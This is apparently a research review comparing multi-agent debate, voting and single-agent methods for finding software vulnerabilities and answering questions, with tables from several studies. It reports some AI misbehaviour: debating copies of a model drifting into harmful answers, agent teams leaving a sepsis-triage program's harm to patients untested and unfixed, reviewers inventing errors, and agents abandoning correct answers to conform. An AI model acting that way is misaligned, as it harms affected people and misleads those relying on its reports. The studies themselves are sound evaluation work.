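Widyasari and colleagues then fine-tuned the agents on 50 pairs from outside the test set. Tuning only the moderator improved VulTrial, and every other choice of agents to tune made it worse. The author agent had conceded two allegations for each one it refuted, but after tuning it refuted four for each one it conceded. With both the author and the researcher tuned, VulTrial judged both functions not vulnerable in 76 per cent of pairs. The tuned moderator's summaries were about 16 per cent shorter, which may have helped the board find the main points. Widyasari and colleagues chose the version with the tuned moderator after trying seven versions on the same 435 pairs, so its score of 22.07 per cent is probably somewhat optimistic.

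The next table starts from the tuned version and removes agents or adds rounds.

| Version | Both right | Reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents, one round | 22.07% | 11.72% | 10.35 points |
| No code author | 14.48% | 9.89% | 4.59 points |
| No code author or moderator | 14.48% | 9.20% | 5.28 points |
| No moderator or review board | 2.07% | 3.22% | −1.15 points |
| All four agents, two rounds | 20.00% | 12.18% | 7.82 points |
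| All four agents, three rounds | 18.62% | 11.49% | 7.13 points |

The defender seems to help VulTrial tell vulnerable functions from fixed ones. Without it, the share of pairs with both functions flagged rose from 35 to 64 per cent, and VulTrial lost more than half of its ability to tell them apart. This is some of the better evidence in these studies that an opposing role helps, since the board kept its instructions and lost only the counter-arguments. But the defender can't be trusted to decide the verdict alone. When it did, it conceded at least one flaw in almost every function, and VulTrial flagged both versions in 94 per cent of pairs.

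The moderator's contribution is unclear. Widyasari and colleagues report that removing it cut the share of right pairs to 7.36 per cent. But all four outcome figures for that test are identical to those for another experiment, in which they tuned three of the agents, so one set may be a copying error.

More rounds made the results worse, with a net increase in false alarms, because both sides gave way. In 31 per cent of reviews, the researcher dropped an allegation after the author disputed it. The author also conceded more of the allegations that remained, making 1.7 concessions per refutation in the first round and three in the third. Du and colleagues saw the same readiness to agree in their early debates, and instructing agents to prosecute or defend evidently doesn't eliminate it.

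### Later systems on the same pairs

Three later papers report much better results on PrimeVul. *VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns each suspected vulnerability into a hypothesis and tests it against the surrounding program. In AEGIS (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), one agent argues both for and against each suspicion, and another audits the arguments. ReasonVul, described in *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), is a debate among three agents that reason in different ways. The table also includes ReVD, a single model fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities, which Fang and colleagues use as a baseline.

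| System | Underlying model | Both right | Reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial, tuned moderator | GPT-4o | 22.1% | 11.7% | 10.3 points |
| VulAgent | GPT-4o | 26.6% | 10.1% | 16.5 points |
| VulAgent | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.7% | 8.7% | 9.0 points |
| AEGIS | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.0% | 14.5% | 13.6 points |
| ReVD | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned | 17.9% | 2.3% | 15.6 points |
| ReasonVul | Phi-4, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 | 40.0% | 0.5% | 39.5 points |

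Peng and colleagues don't report reversed pairs, so the figure for ReasonVul comes from its recall of 79.8 per cent and its false positive rate of 40.2 per cent. The systems use different models and can read different material besides the function, and only a few rows can be compared directly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Checking a suspicion against the rest of the program

VulTrial reads one function at a time, but a flaw often depends on code elsewhere. For example, copying text into a fixed-size space can be dangerous, but not if the function that supplied the text has already rejected inputs that are too long. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which VulTrial reported five flaws in a sound function from the libevent library. One was that the program might write past the end of a block of memory, although the code allocates enough memory for everything it copies.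 Others assumed that an attacker could control values that only the program sets.

VulAgent works in four steps.

1. **Inspection.** A dispatcher reads the code and picks from ten inspectors, each with one concern, such as memory, file permissions or logins. Three general inspectors always take part, and all of them report anything suspicious.
2. **Hypothesis.** A planner turns each report into a list of conditions that must hold and a path by which an attacker's input could reach the dangerous operation.
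3. **Conditions.** A third agent looks for evidence about each condition in the surrounding program. If the condition is "the input is too long" and a caller rejects long inputs, the hypothesis fails.
4. **Path.** A last agent checks whether any safeguard along the path would stop the attack.

No agent plays the defence. Facts about the program take over that job, and a suspicion that survives them becomes the verdict.

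With GPT-4o, VulAgent's difference was 16.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the untuned VulTrial. However, VulTrial's figures match those in its own paper, where it received only the function, while VulAgent also received surrounding code for 304 of the 435 pairs. VulAgent's difference was 18.0 points on the pairs with surrounding code and 10.0 on the pairs without it. These are different pairs, so the surrounding code may not explain the whole gap.

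Both filters are necessary. VulAgent's difference fell to 5.3 points without the condition check and to 3.6, below VulTrial's, without the path check. The inspectors alone flag far too much. The full procedure takes about nine model calls per function and generates 7,037 tokens, more than twice as many as VulTrial.

Wang and colleagues report their largest gain, about 450 per cent, on a second benchmark called SVEN. The test set has only about 80 pairs, of which VulAgent got 26.5 per cent right (roughly 22 pairs) and VulTrial got 4.8 per cent right (roughly four).

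A further experiment on SVEN is more informative about debate because the methods differed only in how they reached a verdict. Wang and colleagues gave every method the type of flaw to look for and the same surrounding code.

| Method | Both right | Reversed | Difference | Repaired functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgement | 36.1% | 12.0% | 24.1 points | 49.4% |
| VulTrial's debate | 25.3% | 7.2% | 18.1 points | 39.8% |
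| VulAgent's checks | 24.1% | 1.2% | 22.9 points | 20.5% |

The single judgement had the largest difference. Debate reduced false alarms, but it reduced the number of real flaws found by more. The six-point gap amounts to only about five pairs, so this is weak evidence that debate does harm, but there is no sign that it helps. VulAgent discriminated about as well as the single judgement and was much more cautious, which would suit a team with little time for false alarms.

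A single agent that had to find the flaw itself had a difference of −1.2 points on SVEN. Knowing what to look for and having the code to check seem to have mattered far more than whether agents argued.

### Arguing both sides from evidence

Fang and colleagues blame the weakness of earlier debates on a lack of evidence. Agents that can't see the rest of a program make plausible claims about it, and in further rounds they concede points without introducing new facts. AEGIS therefore collects the evidence before the debate begins.

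One agent marks suspicious lines, assuming that every outside input is hostile. A second follows the variables in those lines through the whole project, using a graph of how data and control pass between functions, and records where each value comes from and where it goes. A verifier then argues that an attacker could exploit the flaw, argues that the code is safe, and reaches a provisional verdict, citing only lines that the second agent recorded. Finally, an auditor checks the citations and can overturn the verdict if it finds a specific error in the reasoning. Because a single agent argues both sides, this is closer to structured self-critique with an outside reviewer than to debate.

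The evidence step showed the later agents many more of the lines that developers went on to change. The line the first agent found most suspicious coincided with only 16 per cent of those lines, whereas the record built from it covered 71 per cent.

AEGIS got 122 pairs right and reversed 63. Fang and colleagues then removed the two reasoning steps in turn, keeping the same evidence.

| Version | Both right | Reversed | Difference |
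|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 122 pairs | 63 pairs | 59 pairs |
| No auditor | 94 pairs | 59 pairs | 35 pairs |
| No argument for and against | 57 pairs | 31 pairs | 26 pairs |

Arguing both sides helped more here than the audit did. Without arguments for both sides, the verifier reasoned loosely, and the auditor rejected so many of its findings that recall fell from 50 to 19 per cent.

The auditor overturned 186 of the 870 verdicts, nearly always from "vulnerable" to "safe". It was right 105 times (56 per cent) and wrong 81 times. The verifier had flagged 300 vulnerable functions and 265 repaired ones, so an auditor that overturned findings at random would have been right 47 per cent of the time. The auditor did better than chance, but it discarded a lot of real flaws. Its mistakes were most common where the flaw was a missing check. The evidence lists the code that exists, and when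 the verifier pointed out a missing safeguard, the auditor tended to dismiss this as speculation. Static analysis tools also have trouble with missing checks, for a similar reason.

The figure of 122 also depends on how many suspicious lines AEGIS investigates, a setting that Fang and colleagues chose using the test pairs. They tried one to ten lines, and two gave the highest number of right pairs. Recall minus the false positive rate was 12.4 points with one line, 13.6 with two and 12.1 with ten, so the setting hardly changed how well AEGIS told the versions apart. It mainly changed how often AEGIS flagged functions, from about 31 per cent with one line to 69 per cent with ten. The number of right pairs peaked near the middle of that range, as the guessing formula would suggest.

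Fang and colleagues describe AEGIS as the first system to get more than 100 of the 435 pairs right. An earlier version of *VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from September, had already reported 116 correct pairs (26.67 per cent). When both systems used DeepSeek-V3.1, AEGIS outperformed VulAgent by 4.6 points.

ReVD, the fine-tuned single model, got only 78 pairs right but reversed 10, so its difference of 68 pairs is larger than AEGIS's 59, though the nine-pair gap could easily be due to chance. Fang and colleagues attribute ReVD's larger difference partly to its flagging most functions, which leaves few pairs to reverse. But flagging most functions also leaves fewer pairs to get right, and random guessing has an expected difference of zero at any flag rate. A better objection to ReVD is that it flagged 58 per cent of the repaired functions, compared with 37 per cent for AEGIS.

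### Three ways of reasoning, then a debate

Of the three later systems, only ReasonVul has separate agents that debate. Peng and colleagues noticed that detectors built on different kinds of reasoning tended to find different flaws, so they gave each agent its own method and source of knowledge.

- The **deductive** agent receives the five most relevant rules from a secure coding standard and checks whether the function breaks them. It runs on Phi-4.
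- The **inductive** agent receives the most similar known vulnerability, with its repair, and looks for the same pattern. It runs on Llama 4 and searches a collection of 6,956 cases, from which Peng and colleagues removed any that appear in the tests.
- The **abductive** agent imagines how an attacker might make the function fail and works backwards to a cause in the code. It runs on DeepSeek-V3 and has no outside source.

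If all three agents give the same verdict, ReasonVul uses it. Otherwise, each agent reads the others' reasoning and either rebuts it or revises its own verdict, for at most two rounds. If they still disagree, ReasonVul labels the function safe.

In one example from the Linux kernel, a large input could make a calculation overflow and lead the program to access memory outside its bounds. The deductive agent had checked a rule about releasing memory and found no breach, and the inductive agent had no similar case to draw on. Only the abductive agent found the problem. It persuaded the other two in the debate, whereas a vote would have judged the function safe.

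Peng and colleagues compared debate with voting on a separate set of PrimeVul pairs. With a majority vote and no discussion, ReasonVul got 21.7 per cent of pairs right. One round of discussion raised this to 26.5 per cent and two rounds to 30.4 per cent, but the score fell with further rounds. The corresponding differences, calculated from accuracy, are 9.4, 18.8 and 25.0 points. This is a clearer gain from discussion than Choi and colleagues found on general benchmarks. One likely reason is that ReasonVul's agents have different knowledge, so one agent's argument can give another a new fact as well as a vote.

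Part of the gain may come from the rule of passing a function as safe when the agents still disagree after the debate. This rule added 4.1 points to the share of right pairs on the test set, compared with settling those disagreements by majority vote. The comparison between debate and voting changes both the discussion and this rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

Peng and colleagues also report that the agents first disagreed on 542 functions, of which debate settled 389 correctly and a majority vote would have settled only 49. The figure of 49 doesn't fit their other results. Working alone, the three agents were right on 58.2, 55.1 and 62.2 per cent of the 870 functions, which makes about 1,526 correct verdicts. ReasonVul was right on 607 functions, 389 of them after debate, so the agents must have agreed on the right answer for the other 218. Those 218 account for 654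 of the correct verdicts, which leaves 872 for the 542 disputed functions. Each disputed function has either one or two correct verdicts, so about 330 must have had two, and a majority vote would have settled those correctly. If the other figures are right, debate settled 72 per cent of the disputed functions correctly and voting would have settled 61 per cent, a much smaller advantage than the published one.

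ReasonVul had much of its lead over VulTrial before any debate. Its abductive agent alone got 27.8 per cent of test pairs right, and the agent's difference of about 24 points was more than twice that of VulTrial with its tuned moderator. Peng and colleagues didn't run VulTrial on ReasonVul's models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the debate from those of the models, the instructions and the retrieved rules and cases.

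ReasonVul's test result is also surprisingly high. With the same two rounds, it got 40.0 per cent of the test pairs right, compared with 30.4 per cent of the pairs used to choose the number of rounds. Systems normally do slightly worse on pairs that weren't used for tuning. The gap is too large to be chance, and Peng and colleagues don't explain it. Only about two test pairs came out reversed, far fewer than for VulTrial, VulAgent or AEGIS, so the result needs to be independently replicated.

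JITVUL is a benchmark of 879 pairs that also supplies the functions that call the suspect code or that it calls. ReasonVul got 28.7 per cent of the pairs right and VulTrial 20.9 per cent. The differences were 27.1 and 13.7 points, respectively. ReasonVul still had a clear but smaller lead on new pairs.

Even the best of these systems would burden its users with false alarms. ReasonVul flagged 40 per cent of the repaired functions. If it performed the same way on 1,000 functions of which 20 were vulnerable, it would find 16 of the flaws and raise almost 400 false alarms. Most sound code resembles known vulnerabilities less closely than repaired functions do, so there would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, but paired tests can't show how many fewer.

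### High recall without discrimination

*MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) shows the risk of measuring only one side of a pair. It combines four agents that review security, correctness, performance and style but don't debate. The system flags code if either the security or the correctness agent raises a warning. The agents use Claude Opus 4.5, fixed patterns and retrieved examples, and a review costs $0.46 per function.

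The test used 202 Python functions from the PyVul benchmark, 100 vulnerable and 102 repaired. MultiVer found 82.7 per cent of the vulnerable ones. Rajan presents this as the best recall yet on PyVul, just ahead of the 81.3 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and argues that missing a flaw is worse than reviewing a false alarm. But MultiVer also flagged 85.0 per cent of the repaired functions, so it was slightly more likely to flag repaired code than vulnerable code.

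Changing the system's settings didn't help.

| Setting | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, any warning counts | 82.7% | 85.0% | −2.3 points |
| The same, without retrieved examples | 92.0% | 94.1% | −2.1 points |
| Weighted vote among agents | 37.7% | 35.3% | +2.4 points |

All three settings perform like random guessing, differing only in how often they flag a function. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had nearly the same recall as the full system, but its precision of 63.9 per cent implies that it flagged only about 46 per cent of the repaired functions. GPT-4 without fine-tuning found only a third of the flaws, but its precision of 65.8 per cent means that it also distinguished vulnerable from repaired versions better than MultiVer did. MultiVer's precision was 48.8 per cent, slightly below that of a program that flagged all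 202 functions, which would have had a precision of 49.5 per cent and perfect recall.

Rajan credits the extra agents with 17 points of recall, because the security agent alone found 65.7 per cent of the flaws. But the paper gives no false positive rate for the security agent, so the extra agents may have raised recall just by flagging more code. MultiVer also detected 91.7 per cent of the flaws in SecurityEval, but all 121 programs in that test are vulnerable, so flagging everything would score 100 per cent.

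The recall and false positive rate imply that MultiVer classified about 48.5 per cent of the 202 functions correctly, slightly fewer than expected from random guessing. Rajan attributes the false alarms mainly to the model's inability to tell a vulnerable function from a nearly identical repaired one. The two may differ by one call that validates an input, and the agents react to the risky operation that both versions contain. Rajan suggests training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions to address this.

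Even a good paired score can mislead if a model's training data included the vulnerabilities, because the model could then flag functions from memory. Paired evaluation guards against this only partly. A model that has memorized a vulnerable function but not its repair will flag both versions and get no credit, but one that has memorized both can get the pair right without any analysis. This could affect the results above, since PrimeVul's pairs come from public repairs. PrimeVul separates training and test code by date, which protects the results of models trained on PrimeVul itself, but general language models may have been trained on the test code from other sources.

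## Comparisons with simpler methods, and studies of errors that groups share

Many of the gains that earlier studies report for debate come from comparing it with a single agent that used much less computation. Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers, but a single agent can also write nine separate answers and have a program pick the most common one. When researchers match the amount of computation, debate loses most of its advantage on questions with one right answer. There is less evidence on harmful requests, and it is more mixed. None of the equal-computation comparisons below tests whether code is secure.

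### Debate and voting on the same budget

Researchers measure a budget in different ways. The simplest is to count model calls, but this leaves out the extra tokens a debater processes when it reads the other agents' answers. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) limits the total tokens that the agents write, including hidden reasoning and messages to one another, and reports the text they read separately. Agents can read more than they write. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debating for three rounds wrote about as much as nine separate samples, but processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

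Debate in that study beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school word problems, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common-sense questions. It had no advantage over a majority vote among the nine samples on any of the three. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average under a matched limit, with many wins and losses on individual questions cancelling out.

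Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compared more methods than the other studies here. They ran five debate systems on nine benchmarks with four models, using about six model calls per question. Seven benchmarks test general knowledge or mathematics, and two test whether short programs written by the models work. None tests safety or security. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini.

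| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | School word problems | Harder mathematics | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, direct answer | 65.3% | 91.1% | 71.7% | 66.7% |
| One agent, step by step | 80.7% | 93.6% | 72.9% | 78.1% |
| Vote among step-by-step answers | 82.1% | 95.7% | 74.0% | not tested |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.7% | 94.9% | 75.4% | 68.1% |
| Liang and colleagues' debate | 75.5% | 90.9% | 51.9% | 63.0% |
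| AgentVerse | 80.4% | 92.7% | 64.5% | 85.6% |

Each debate system was significantly better than one agent reasoning step by step in at most 20 per cent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the systems did beat a direct answer, the usual baseline in earlier papers. AgentVerse led in programming, probably because it runs the code and reads the results, which the other systems don't do.

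The comparison is slightly unfair to debate because Du and colleagues did not tell their debaters to reason step by step. Adding that instruction improved the debaters' results, so its absence explains part of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing models. When each agent's replies came at random from GPT-4o-mini or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Du and colleagues' debate method averaged 76.7 per cent, compared with 74.3 when GPT-4o-mini debated with itself. They describe this as a 5.8 per cent improvement over the average of the two models reasoning alone. But in their tests GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0 per cent reasoning alone, so someone who knew which model was better would gain nothing from the mixed debate.

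A single agent can also use its budget for one long line of reasoning, which works less well than voting on some tasks. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), the model Falcon3-7B scored 81.5 per cent on school word problems with one long attempt and 91.4 per cent with debate. Voting on separate answers improved the score as much as debate did, so the gain came from making several attempts.

On harder general-knowledge questions, one careful attempt can beat debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a small Ministral model prompted to try several approaches and verify its work scored 70.0 per cent with about 1,500 tokens, while three rounds of debate scored 62.0 per cent with about 28,600. On hard arithmetic, the study's Qwen model scored 58.8 per cent with debate and 43.5 per cent with a longer single attempt, but it scored 61.0 per cent when it revised its answers alone, with less than a third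 of the tokens used in debate.

Very difficult problems may be an exception, because a vote can't pick out a correct answer that appears only once. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared voting, self-revision and debate, with 16 answers allowed for each method. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, voting scored 81.3 per cent on a standard set of mathematics problems and debate scored at most 80.2. On much harder competition problems, debate scored at most 16.7 per cent and voting 15.6, a difference of less than one problem. Debate doubled the smallest model's score on the competition problems, from 2.2 to 4.4 per cent, but voting was ahead with GPT-4o.

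### An equal-cost test on harmful requests

Yang and colleagues also tested safety, using instructions that didn't mention it. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the final answers were harmful. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model revised its own answers, it became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Debate among copies of the model also made harmful answers more common, but to a lesser extent. In two cases, every copy began with a safe answer and the debate still ended with a harmful one.

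Debate among copies of the same model raised the rate of harmful answers for every Qwen model except the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. But when models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families debated each other, the rate usually fell to about that of the safest member, and a Qwen and Llama pair had a lower rate than either model alone. The safest model sometimes gave a harmful answer at first, then changed it after reading another model's refusal.

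This may help explain why peer debate reduced unsafe answers in RedDebate, where each group also contained three different models. It doesn't explain why self-revision helped in RedDebate but did harm here. The wording of the instructions could be responsible, since Yang and colleagues found that models tended to justify a refusal at first and then revise their answers to be more helpful.

Majority voting, the strongest alternative to debate in the mathematics tests, is missing from these comparisons because a program can't take a majority vote among free-text answers. The nearest substitute is a classifier that discards unsafe samples, and RedDebate's own budget test suggests that this could work nearly as well as debate.

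### How the group decides

Groups can decide by voting or by talking until enough members agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules and three levels of consensus, using three agents running on the same Llama 3 model. The agents worked on three sets of knowledge questions and three reasoning tasks, including reading comprehension and murder mysteries. None of the tests involved safety or code.

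With the 8-billion-parameter model, consensus averaged 2.8 points higher than voting on the knowledge questions but 13.2 points lower on the reasoning tasks. The reasoning gap depends heavily on the murder mysteries, where voting led by 26.4 points. On StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, voting led by only 0.2 points.

The amount of computation also differed between the two kinds of rule. Groups that voted talked for 3.4 rounds on average, because they couldn't vote until the third round, while groups seeking consensus stopped after an average of 1.4. The single agent had one attempt, so the study doesn't show how debate compares with one agent given the same amount of computation.

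In a separate test on StrategyQA, adding agents raised accuracy slightly, while adding rounds before the vote lowered it slightly. Kaesberg and colleagues improved performance by up to 3.3 per cent by having every agent draft an answer before reading the others' answers. A second method, which also limited communication between agents, improved it by up to 7.4 per cent. Both results suggest that groups benefit from independent attempts at least as much as from longer discussion.

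### What one agent can find in code

The equal-cost studies mostly use small or old models, and single agents have since become much better at finding bugs. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a December study in which Anthropic tested four ways of using a model to find logic bugs, but did not test debate. A logic bug breaks a rule the program should follow, called an invariant. For example, a compression program's output might not expand back into the original file.

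The test used 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. Claude Mythos 5 received the unrepaired source code and submitted inputs that might expose a bug. A bug counted as found if an input made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently.

| Method | Found from source code alone | Found when also told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
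| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzz testing guided by the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution guided by the model | 0 | 2 |

Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead to each result. When the model had the invariants, it found 13 bugs while reading the code for symbolic execution, but the software that runs it confirmed only two.

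Telling the model the invariant nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found. The lone reviewer in this test mainly lacked information about what the code was supposed to do, so an opponent that also lacked it might not have helped. An agent assigned to work out the invariants might be more useful, but the study didn't test one.

Newer models also found more bugs without a second agent. Reviewing only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A debate system using Claude Mythos 5.2 would therefore have to find more than 15 to show an advantage.

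The test is small. Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run, so a wrong guess carried no penalty, unlike in paired evaluation. Because the bugs were public, Anthropic also asked each model about them without showing it the code, to check whether it might have seen them in training.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Both voting and debate work best when the agents make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the collection with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. In the collection with 349 models, where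 questions usually had more options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A team of leading models from different developers may therefore be less diverse than it seems.

A judgement of "safe" or "vulnerable" has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't capture how often two models are wrong about the same item, which is what matters for these judgements. A study of code feedback gives some evidence on how often this happens.

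Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect student programs, then had all 14 judge whether the feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid.

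A majority vote made little difference because most judges accepted most items. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, in which any four of the 14 judges could reject an item. The next table applies their rates to 1,000 pieces of feedback, of which 75 are invalid.

| Rule | Invalid feedback rejected | Valid feedback wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14 of 75 (19.2%) | not given |
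| Veto by any four judges | 23 of 75 (30.9%) | 42 of 925 (4.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 40 of 75 (53.5%) | 150 of 925 (16.2%) |

The veto caught more bad feedback than the majority vote but still missed more than two thirds of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more by itself but raised many more false alarms. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so it might work less well on other data.

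The majority vote's result suggests that the judges share errors. If 14 judges each independently caught a quarter of the invalid items, at least seven would reject a given invalid item only about 4 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 19.2 per cent, which suggests that the judges tend to catch the same obvious mistakes and miss the same subtle ones. They worked separately, so the study doesn't show whether discussion would have made them stricter.

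### Discussion that turns right answers into wrong ones

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and had them debate for two rounds in a format like Du and colleagues'. On three sets of questions, they compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after the debate.

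Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. On school word problems, it raised accuracy for six of the ten groups. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but a few are large.

| Group | General knowledge, before and after debate | School word problems, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
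| Three Llama | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

The group with one of each model improved on both tasks, probably because the others sometimes switched to the stronger model's answer when they would otherwise have outvoted it. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 per cent on general knowledge, so the debate recovered only part of the accuracy lost by adding weaker models.

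More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents they would be rewarded for correct answers, not for agreement, didn't reduce these switches. In Choi and colleagues' mathematical model, discussion leaves average accuracy unchanged, but a tendency to conform can lower it. Hostile input or a persuasive but mistaken member can also mislead the agents in a debate.

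### Fresh reviews and extra rounds

A separate review avoids some of this pressure because the reviewer never sees the discussion. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 28.6 per cent when it reviewed the work in a fresh conversation and 27.1 per cent when it did so in the conversation that had produced the work, a difference that is not statistically significant. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7 per cent, significantly worse than the fresh review.

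The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh conversation over a single self-review. Song withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run whose records might not have been genuine model output. The corrected result supports fresh conversations less strongly than Khullar and colleagues' experiment does, although their experiment measured bias in approving work and Song's measured how many errors a reviewer finds.

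In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) then tried a second round of review on the same material. In one version, the reviewer asked questions, read answers from an author agent and reviewed the work again. In another, a new reviewer started from scratch, and its findings were added to the first reviewer's.

| Procedure | Planted errors found, of 5 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
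| Second round after questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Second round by a fresh reviewer | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

These scores are higher than in the previous study mainly because Song improved the program that matches findings to errors. The extra round found a few more errors but added far more false alarms. According to Song, a reviewer asked for more errors will invent some once it has found the easy ones. Some reviewers also began criticising the author's answers instead of the work.

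The scoring exaggerates the harm a little because it counts repeated findings against a reviewer. Without the repeats, precision still falls from 34 per cent for one review to 26 and 24 per cent for the two-round versions. Real errors that nobody planted also count as false alarms. A team that worries mainly about missed flaws might want the fresh second reviewer, which found about half an error more per item but also raised four or five more false alarms.

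A different model may be a better choice for that second review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. These counts don't account for false alarms, and they come from one of the better pairs of runs. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer may explain much of the gain. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

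### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also fail as a group without persuading one another of anything false. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The agents in each team cooperated and all ran on the same model.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

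With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points.

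Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to the others. The programmers tested their own parts but were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it missed sick patients. Averaged over the models, the single agent led the team by 24.1 points. Adjusting for whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it reduced the lead to 3.9 points. These behaviours therefore statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap, but an experiment that changed only those behaviours would give stronger evidence that they cause it. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

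The team then tried several remedies. Review by a paired agent, the other programmers or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Two other changes worked better.

| Change to the team | Average gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points |
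| Written safety specification | 15.2 points |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety specification and safety lead | 31.8 points |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. The safety lead and the specification each helped unevenly when used alone, and the combination was the most reliable on both tasks. The safety lead restored testing and repair of the finished program. The specification hardly affected testing or repair, but it seems to have helped by making the programmers more cautious in their own parts.

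The same approach worked when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful requests such as evading sanctions. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent, and adding a safety document raised them further. A Claude model graded the proposals, and Srinivasan and colleagues did not test models from other developers.

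## Reports from real vulnerability searches

In a real vulnerability search, unlike in a benchmark, nobody knows in advance where the flaws are, so the software's maintainers have to judge each report. In 2026, several groups described such searches in which some agents dispute what others find. The systems clearly found real flaws in widely used software, but the evidence that the disputes helped them do so is much weaker.

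### Acceptance by maintainers as a measure

Maintainers know their program and gain nothing from a high score for someone else's system, so their acceptance of a report is better evidence than a model judge's verdict. A newly discovered flaw is also unlikely to be in a model's training data.

But the number of accepted reports depends on how many people can check them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives figures up to 22 May 2026 for Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview.

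| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Found to be real | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
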